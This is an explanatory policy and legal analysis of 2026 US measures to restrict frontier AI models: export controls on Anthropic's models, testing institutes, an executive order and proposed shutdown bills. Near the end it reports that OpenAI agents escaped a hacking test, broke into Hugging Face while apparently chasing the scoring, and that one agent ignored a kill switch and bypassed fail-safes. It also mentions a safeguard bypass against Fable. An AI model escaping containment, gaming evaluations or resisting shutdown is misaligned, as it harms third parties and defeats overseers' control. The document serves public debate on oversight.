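The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President restrict many dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. The Treasury Department uses it to run most American sanctions. Using IEEPA instead of export law would spare the government from having to argue that a chat with a model is the same as handing over technology, because Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services.

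Executive Order 13873, from President Trump's first term, declared an emergency over foreign adversaries that exploit weaknesses in American information and communications technology. But the order was designed to control imports, and it requires officials to decide which countries or people are adversaries. Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

The bigger obstacle is the Berman Amendment, a part of IEEPA that bars the government from using the Act to control "informational materials". It protects the exchange of information across borders. A model's answers are mostly text, so a developer or customer could claim that protection for them. The government might reply that working attack code is a tool rather than information. ECRA has no such exception, so the Harvard Law Review considers IEEPA an even weaker basis for the June order than export law.

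### Legion Legaltech v. United States

Anthropic negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion Legaltech, sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers, had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It asked a judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

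Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable and that the government had exceeded its powers under both ECRA and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion also argued that the Berman Amendment protected Fable and its answers.

One week after Legion filed the complaint, Lutnick lifted the controls. The ban ended through negotiation, so no court ruled on whether it had been lawful. Courts usually decline to judge an order that is no longer in force. They sometimes make an exception when the government remains free to reimpose it, and Lutnick had expressly kept that option open.

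The case shows a weakness of reviewing orders only after they take effect. The order removed a product from the world market within a few hours and lasted eighteen days. A court would have had to move very quickly to rule on it in that time, and the company with the most at stake had good reasons to end its dispute with the government.

### A request to OpenAI

The government took a different approach to OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before release.

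On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The company called this a short-term step towards a wider release. In its announcement, OpenAI objected to making such a process "the long-term default", saying that this kept the best tools from users and developers.

OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a White House official denied the government had cleared it, saying "No such permission is required or granted", and took the view that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which rules out mandatory licensing of new models. But ten days after he signed it, his administration had required a licence for two of them under export law.

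OpenAI could legally refuse, but it had just seen Anthropic lose its two best models after resisting a similar request. After the Anthropic order, a person familiar with the matter had told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime", because companies would no longer want to cross the White House.

OpenAI's customers had less legal recourse than Anthropic's. Legion could go to court because the Commerce Department had issued an order under named legal provisions. A company that needed GPT-5.6 in late June had no order to challenge. The government had made no formal finding, and it could say that OpenAI had made its own decision.

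### Arguments over the order

Sacks defended the order publicly. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious flaw, that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the government had used export controls as a last resort. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other models national security threats because they had not reached the level of Mythos. Models at or above that level would have to go through the administration so that it could strengthen the government's defences first.

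This argument has some merit, because a government that suspects a widely used model is helping attackers may not have weeks to gather proof. The FAA also grounded the 737 MAX on preliminary evidence. But the FAA published its reasons, whereas Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the problem and that the letter contained no specific details.

Anthropic disputed the danger. It tested several older and weaker models and said they could all reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, read the report and said the researchers had asked questions that normal defenders would ask. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, more than eighty cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

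These critics were not all independent, since Anthropic had an interest in its own test results and had given Moussouris the report. The comparison with weaker models is still important evidence because, if it is correct, the order removed an ability that attackers could easily get elsewhere. The government could have checked the comparison and published its findings, but it kept its reasons private.

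On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the evidence of a military-intelligence risk and whether the Commerce Department had tested all models against the same standard. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that ECRA requires before it identifies an emerging technology. Finally, they asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted and who would decide.

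Some observers suspected retaliation because the defence department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk only months earlier. Defence Secretary Hegseth celebrated the new order. His reaction does not prove that the order was retaliation, and Amazon's warning gave officials a separate reason to act. But a published standard that applied to every developer would have made the suspicion easier to dismiss.

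In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same evening, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days earlier, Amodei had proposed a power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism.

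### The limits of export law

Export law allowed the government to act about a day after Jassy's warning, without a hearing or a judge. But export law applies to a model because of foreign access, regardless of how dangerous the model is. The order did not prohibit Anthropic from serving an American criminal, who could have used the bypass described in Amazon's report as easily as a foreign one.

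The worldwide shutdown therefore resulted partly from how Anthropic managed its accounts. A developer that could verify nationality could obey a similar letter and keep selling the model to Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig has advised business users of AI to identify which of their staff are foreign nationals and how those staff access restricted models. As more companies do this, a future order is likely to interrupt less of a model's domestic use.

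Export law is even less able to stop a training run. A company that trains a model on American computers, with a staff of citizens and permanent residents, exports nothing, even if it then uses the model internally. Commerce might claim that the finished model would eventually reach foreigners, but that would justify requiring a licence for the later export rather than halting the training.

The deemed-export rule gives the department some influence over training, because frontier developers employ many foreign researchers. An is-informed letter could forbid a company from giving those researchers the weights of an unfinished model. This would have a stronger legal basis than the ban on ordinary users. It could slow the work badly, but the remaining staff could lawfully continue.

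Such a letter could also make the model less safe. Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. The June order had already created this risk by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from both models for two weeks while the company was working on a better safeguard.

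## Who judges whether a model is dangerous

A government that wants to stop dangerous models first has to work out which ones are. In June 2026 the Commerce Department's own testing centre, CAISI, seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the department took it offline. Nobody with the power to act had to consider the results, and Transformer found that they had little influence on the decision.

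Where officials do have to listen to an assessor, the assessor can largely determine when the government intervenes. If a rule applies only to models above some threshold, whoever sets the threshold decides which models get attention. If it is too low, testers spend their time on harmless models, and if it is too high, dangerous models get through and officials may never learn that they missed them.

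Test results also depend on the tester's choices, such as how many attempts to make and which version of the model to test. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, reported how Anthropic's Mythos Preview had done on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. According to *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, by the commentator thezvi, the model completed one range in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. If its true success rate on the harder range was 30%, a tester who made only three attempts would have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing only failures. An older version of the same model had done noticeably worse when the institute tested it earlier.

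Testing is even harder for agents. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, points out that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight will miss any serious mistake it made along the way. There is no standard process for examining all the steps. A hacking test can show that an agent can break into a company's systems, but not whether it would do so unasked.

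### CAISI

The Biden administration founded CAISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, dropping the word "safety". According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, its new tasks would be to sign agreements with developers, help companies write voluntary standards, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security, such as help with biological weapons. It would also check foreign models for backdoors.

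CAISI cannot make a developer cooperate. NIST's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from the Biden years and give it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and they left out other frontier developers. In May 2026 CAISI announced it would also work with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. White House officials then told CAISI to take the announcement down.

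The centre has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and some officials blamed his removal on the administration's feud with the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The staff is small, but Transformer reported in the summer that it had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models do what people intend. The Associated Press has since reported departures.

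CAISI used to publish its assessments of models. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, told it to stop while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Cairncross coordinates the government's cybersecurity policy. Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, and in November CAISI was still not publishing its research.

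In October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. According to CNA's summary of the story, the three would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage CAISI. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the government makes decisions about AI. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

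Critics fear that political officials could now alter or bury findings that the AI industry dislikes. Supporters hope the arrangement will bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The June episode suggests the supporters have a point, since testers cannot prevent much if nobody consults them. CAISI also had little independence to lose, because it already answered to Lutnick. But while it published its reports, outsiders could compare its assessment of a model with the developer's. Without those reports, Congress and the public would find it hard to tell whether anyone had changed a result.

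### The British institute

Press reports disagree about how far CAISI's funding falls short of the British institute's, mainly because they count the American money differently. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its counterpart's, while Transformer says the British institute has almost six times as much. The Associated Press uses CAISI's regular allocation of $10 million a year. Transformer adds half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, for a total of $15 million this year. Both reports therefore imply a similar British budget, between about $80 million and just under $90 million. The British institute also has more than three times the staff.

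The British institute has no direct regulatory powers either, but it seems to carry more weight within its government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former AI chief at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in September 2025. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found some and reported them privately.

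Some members of Congress want to strengthen CAISI. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in June, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most the House's spending rules allowed. An earlier draft bill would have authorised $100 million. Writing CAISI into law would make it harder for a president to abolish, but would not require anyone to act on its results.

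### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after abandoning a nearly identical draft in May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had invited AI executives to a signing ceremony, then cancelled it under pressure from Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former AI czar David Sacks. Some officials had talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new drugs, but both the draft and the final order ruled that out. The final order gives the government 30 days to review a model (Business Standard, *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*), down from 90 in the draft.

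#### The threshold

Section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, puts the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of creating a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. CISA is the part of the homeland security department that protects civilian government networks. The three agencies had sixty days to create the process, and had to consult several White House officials, as well as the commerce secretary through the head of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI.

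The agencies must also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes this determination after consulting others, including the national cyber director and the head of CISA. This wording most naturally means that the director sets the threshold, but it leaves some doubt about whether he also rules on each model. If he does, a developer would struggle to dispute a ruling that rested on secret tests.

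The order contains no other definition of a covered frontier model, and the only capability it counts is hacking. A model that could help someone design a biological virus but was poor at breaking into computers would not qualify. The computing threshold in earlier rules is a cruder measure of danger, but it is public, and a developer can calculate before training whether a model will cross it. The NSA's threshold measures danger more directly, but it can be applied only once there is a model to test, and a developer may have to ask the government whether its model is covered.

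#### The voluntary framework

The order also required agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask whether a model still under development was a covered frontier model. It could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. This access comes before any outside partners receive the model, although news reports often described it as a review before public release. A developer that offered only one week would still be following the framework.

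The government would also help choose the trusted partners. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that officials could use this role against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The defence department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk three months before.

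The order states that nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but this limit applies only to Section 3. Another clause preserves every agency's existing legal powers, so the Commerce Department did not contradict the order when it required Anthropic to get an export licence ten days later. A further clause denies private parties any right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not sue officials for ignoring the promise of voluntariness.

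The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the framework voluntary "with mandatory implications", and Anthropic's experience gave other developers reason to agree.

#### What the agencies have done

The order also required the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, known as Gold Eagle, within thirty days. AI models can now find software flaws faster than companies can repair them. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm that they are real, decide which ones need fixing first and distribute the repairs. Companies take part voluntarily, and the order gives the clearinghouse no power over the models. It could still help assessors, whose evidence now comes mostly from tests, by showing them what models find in real software. In July the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in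 the 2027 budget.

An official said in August that the testing framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the White House had still not released it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The government can make a better case for hiding the test questions than for hiding the rules for submitting a model. An article in Tech Policy Press raises the questions of who evaluates the models, on what terms, and who finds out the results.

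The Congressional Research Service also identified weaknesses that publication would not fix. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find a model's dangers. Federal computers holding sensitive details of many models would also attract spies.

### Commerce against the security agencies

By May 2026 the Commerce Department was deciding who could use Mythos, and thezvi described it as fighting the intelligence agencies over who should be in charge. The June order was a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted testing to give more weight to security. Some officials complained that the order created a new group to duplicate CAISI's work. OpenAI urged the administration to preserve CAISI's power. Sacks warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow the release of new models.

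A national security memorandum issued three days after the order left CAISI out of its section on AI threats. It told the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the head of the NSA to help companies secure their data centres and technology. The intelligence agencies have also sought a larger role in evaluating models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. One reported proposal would put a testing centre under the director of national intelligence.

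Some lawmakers on the House Science Committee have discussed moving CAISI to the energy, defence or state department. According to Transformer, their main reason is that the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which may conflict with safety. But the energy and defence departments have conflicts too. The state department would be useful for agreements with allies but has less obvious experience of testing models. The AI Security and Innovation Act would only order a study of moving CAISI out of NIST while keeping it in Commerce, and Transformer expects no move soon.

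#### The case for civilian testers

A civilian agency can publish what it finds. Other researchers can then repeat its tests and catch mistakes, and a hospital can use the results to decide whether to trust a model with its records. American road-safety regulators, for example, crash cars into walls, publish the data and use it to set national standards.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows risks to privacy, consumers and civil rights. The June order is an example, since its threshold is based only on hacking. Publication also helps anyone who wants to challenge a decision, as the public record helped Anthropic against the defence department.

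#### The case for security agencies

The NSA knows which flaws foreign hackers exploit and how skilled the best of them are, so it can judge whether a model gives attackers anything they don't already have. This question was in dispute over Fable in June.

Secrecy also protects the tests. If a developer knew the tasks, it could train a model to handle them in a way that hid its wider abilities. A detailed report on a successful attack might also teach criminals how to repeat it.

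But the NSA also uses these models. The June memorandum told security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. An agency that uses these models might be reluctant to call one too dangerous to build, even if it would readily call it too dangerous for the public.

An agency can keep its tests secret and still publish its conclusions. The British institute took an interim director from signals intelligence and works with the country's National Cyber Security Centre, yet it publishes results such as those for Mythos Preview. The NSA could write the hardest hacking tasks and keep them secret, while CAISI published whether a model had passed and how confident the testers were. Neither the June order nor CAISI's agreements with developers require this.

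### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which he had just told agencies to call "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. His vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic for the defence department. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Trump's post, reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026).

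None of the four leaders comes from the energy department or Commerce. The members include Vice President JD Vance, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth and Bessent, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. That list is incomplete, so the energy secretary may also be a member. The force's remit includes threats to energy infrastructure.

The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role. The report is due on 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement. The force will review how the government learns of hacks and other failures, and recommend better ways to respond under existing law. It may also consider whether developers should be legally required to report security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.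 Officials have said that industry will remain the primary manager of the risks.

Trump's announcement gave the force no power to inspect developers or issue stop orders. It matters because of the advice it gives and the agencies its members run. Its charter also allows it to continue beyond 120 days or pass its functions to a government agency, so it could shape a permanent regulator. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the force lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress.

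At its first meeting, in mid-October, the force adopted its charter and asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study the risks. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) lists three subjects for the study: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. This view of danger is broader than the June order's. However, Sacks, a leading critic of strict model testing, co-chairs the council, so he will help decide how serious the risks are.

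Kupor has suggested a larger role for the government than the June order describes. He told CNBC, "We're not just going to sit around and wait for the companies", according to MeriTalk. He said outside auditors could report to a company's board, while officials could still check compliance and take enforcement action. He did not support slowing AI development in general, arguing that foreign rivals would carry on.

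### The White House Accord

The companies' side of this arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September. According to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, on the Czech news site iDNES.cz, each company committed to install internal controls that track what its models can do, set up a team to run those controls, work with independent outside auditors, and form an independent committee to oversee the team.

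The Accord is voluntary, but it could matter in court. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that such promises can shape what counts as reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that did not sign. Someone harmed by a model might argue that its developer was careless to skip an audit that its rivals had accepted. The White House was considering whether to turn the Accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

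On 3 December officials from the force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set a timetable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have convened an independent committee of each board by then to review compliance.

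Under the Accord, the developer hires the people who judge its models. An outside auditor may know more about a model than the government does, but AI companies can limit what outside evaluators see and stop using them. Companies also pay their own financial auditors, but American law sets standards for those auditors' work and penalties for failing to meet them, and the Accord has no equivalent. Under the Accord's timetable, the boards may also hold their first compliance reviews only a day before the force's report is due, which would leave the force little time to use them.

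## Bills that would let an agency order a shutdown

Testers can warn officials that a model is dangerous, but no AI law yet lets those officials stop it. Four proposals from the second half of 2026 would change that. One would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, and another would let the Commerce Department do so. A third, which Anthropic has circulated in Congress, would have Commerce ask a judge for the order. The fourth would immediately pause advanced AI development and create a new department to decide when it could resume.

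### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown, acting through CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency. It covers AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the technology to outsiders and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. CISA would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after.

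Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to cut off users and shut their systems down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. The term covers interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system that hides its abilities or actions from monitoring, and a loss of control. It also covers unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

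If the secretary determined, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, that a covered incident had occurred, the secretary could order anything from the suspension of one account to a full shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Fines would run up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

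The bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for lifting it. The secretary can issue an order only after an incident, so a test showing that a model could help make a biological weapon would not be enough.

Ted Lieu, the California Democrat sponsoring the bill, has cited the June order against Anthropic as a reason to pass it. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) reports that he complained the Commerce Department had to rely awkwardly on an export law. But his bill would probably not have authorised the order either. Officials were alarmed because Amazon's researchers had got around Fable's safeguards, and a bypass by a human user is not in itself a covered incident.

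### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's training, release or internal use before any harm occurs, if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The office of its Republican sponsor, Rep. Jay Obernolte, has emphasised the bill's other rules, on transparency, audits and incident reports.

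That means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to give help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade human control.

In an emergency the secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, based on a preliminary judgement and without a technical assessment. The developer could apply for a hearing within ten days and would get a decision within 30 days of applying. At the hearing the secretary would have to show that the evidence supported the order. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and each renewal would require new findings. Apart from constitutional claims, courts could review only final orders,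 so a developer might wait about six weeks before a judge considered the facts. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

An order would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by making small changes to the model and renaming it.

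The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both this bill and the Kill Switch Act as written, a court might refuse to enforce a homeland security order based on such a risk. But the clause might not prevent a repeat of what happened in June, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter relied on the danger of foreign military intelligence.

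Under the reporting rules, the government would learn more about what happens inside companies. Developers would have 72 hours to report a loss of control or the theft of model weights. Large developers would also send Commerce a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, similarly suggested assessing the most capable models inside each company every quarter. She said unreleased models could be misused internally or leak to adversaries.

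### Anthropic's draft

In autumn 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting to lawmakers. Its harm threshold is close to the FRONTIER Act's. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, which summarises Politico's report, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or severe injuries. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's controls.

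Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess developers periodically and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, but could not suspend it alone. The judge would review a suspension before it took effect, whereas the FRONTIER Act provides for review afterwards. No other federal agency could independently halt a model's development, deployment or internal use.

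Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that, according to an Anthropic spokesperson, the draft represents a framework the company had promoted since June. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework covered models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in research spending. The framework also listed a fourth danger, AI that speeds up AI development, which news reports about the draft do not mention. If the draft omits this danger, the government could not intervene against a model that was rapidly improving its successors until one of the other dangers became imminent.

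The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that the thresholds are high and that the draft comes from a company it would regulate. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* argues that letting developers pay their evaluators creates a conflict of interest. The draft would forbid payments that depend on the result, but an evaluator might still be lenient to keep a client. The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness because developers would also hire the organisations that assess them, though Commerce would license those organisations and could revoke their licences.

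### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, covers AI models trained with at least 10^25 operations. According to The Standard, it would ban anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a covered model, or deploying one not yet released, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules.

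This threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. The 30,000 chips that would take about 96 days to perform 10^26 operations would perform 10^25 in under ten days. If each chip cost $2 an hour to rent, the shorter run would cost about $14 million and the longer one about $139 million. At that price, the Kill Switch Act's $100 million test would cover roughly the same models as the FRONTIER Act. But computing tends to get cheaper, so over time developers could train larger models for less than $100 million, and the Kill Switch Act would not cover them. CISA could correct for this in its annual update. The FRONTIER Act lets Commerce raise its computing threshold but not lower it, so Commerce could not adjust the threshold if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing.

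The ban on fine-tuning, if read strictly, could make released models less safe, because a developer that found a dangerous flaw could switch the model off or filter its answers but could not retrain it to remove the flaw. The sponsors may intend an exception for repairs, but their summary does not mention one.

The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence. Sanders and Casar define this in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. AI capable of disempowering humanity would also count. The new department would monitor models at every stage of development and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

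The first part of the definition could apply to products already on sale. Sanders announced the bill on 3 September, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. If Astra does qualify, it might also count as superintelligence under the sponsors' summary, though most researchers use that word for something far more capable than people.

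### The bills side by side

The table also includes S. 2938, the energy department testing bill.

| Bill | Agency | Models covered | Trigger | Who decides | Review | Penalty | Training and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security | Over $100 million of computing, with at least $500 million in yearly revenue | A covered incident outside structured testing | Homeland security secretary | Reconsideration by the secretary and review by the D.C. Circuit | Up to $20 million a day | No express power over training; internal use uncertain |
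| FRONTIER Act | Commerce | Over 10^26 operations | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | Departmental hearing, then a federal court | Up to $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison | Both |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce | Over 10^25 operations, from large companies, in the June framework | Imminent danger of over 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Before the order | Not reported | Covers release and use; power over training unclear |
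| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | New AI department | At least 10^25 operations for the pause | Automatic for the pause; superintelligence for the permanent ban | Congress imposes the pause; the department enforces the ban | Not reported | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | Training yes; internal use unclear |
| S. 2938 | Energy | Over 10^26 operations | Failure to take part in testing | Nobody can block a model for failing the tests | No procedure in the bill | At least $1 million a day | Information only; no power to halt either |

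### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI said the test prompted the models to pursue "advanced exploitation", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). AI agents built on GPT-5.6 and unreleased models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

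OpenAI's technical report, also from August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The attack was over before anyone knew whom to send a shutdown order to, so an order could only have stopped the agents from doing it again.

It is unclear whether the Kill Switch Act would have applied. The Act covers a company only if it offers "such technology" to outsiders and earned $500 million from it the year before. If the phrase means a particular model, neither GPT-5.6 nor the unreleased models met the test. GPT-5.6 went on general sale on 9 July, so it earned nothing in 2025. On that reading, the Act would not cover any new model until at least the January after its release. If the phrase means expensive AI systems in general, OpenAI qualified because of its older models, and the Act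 could cover the unreleased ones too. The second reading makes more sense of the bill, and CISA could adopt it by rule.

The Act also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and this one began in a test. But the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. The department could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents got out. OpenAI could reply that "other structured testing" does not require a controlled environment. The sponsors could settle this by adding a sentence that covers any system that escapes a test.

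The FRONTIER Act would have required a report if the models exceeded the bill's computing threshold. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, argues that a model that breaks out of its test environment has evaded its developer's control. The bill makes an exception when a model deceives its developer during a test, but not for a loss of control. OpenAI would have had until about 23 July to report, counting from when it identified its agents. Under the Kill Switch Act, it would have had until about 4 August.

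An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would have been harder to justify, because the breach did not kill anyone or cause close to $1 billion in damage. The commerce secretary could have argued that agents able to break into Hugging Face might attack a hospital or power company next. That argument might have supported a provisional order while investigators worked out what had happened. But if OpenAI could show it had contained the agents, the secretary would have struggled to prove that a catastrophe was still imminent.

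Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have had to convince a judge of a similar danger. It is unclear whether the judge could have suspended an internal test, because news reports describe a power over a model's release and use.

The Sanders–Casar pause could have prevented the breach if it had begun before OpenAI trained the models. If it had begun afterwards, OpenAI might still have been able to run the test, because evaluating a finished model is not training and is not usually considered deployment. Before adopting a pause partly to prevent such escapes, Congress would need to decide whether developers may keep testing the models they already have.

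### Homeland security as the deciding agency

Supporters of the Kill Switch Act have mostly defended the shutdown power itself rather than the choice of department. Lieu said the government needs "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". Roll Call reported that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. Tom's Hardware reports that one OpenAI agent failed to respond to a kill switch and bypassed several fail-safes before staff stopped it manually. The incident is good evidence for requiring companies to have a working shutdown mechanism, whichever agency gives the order.

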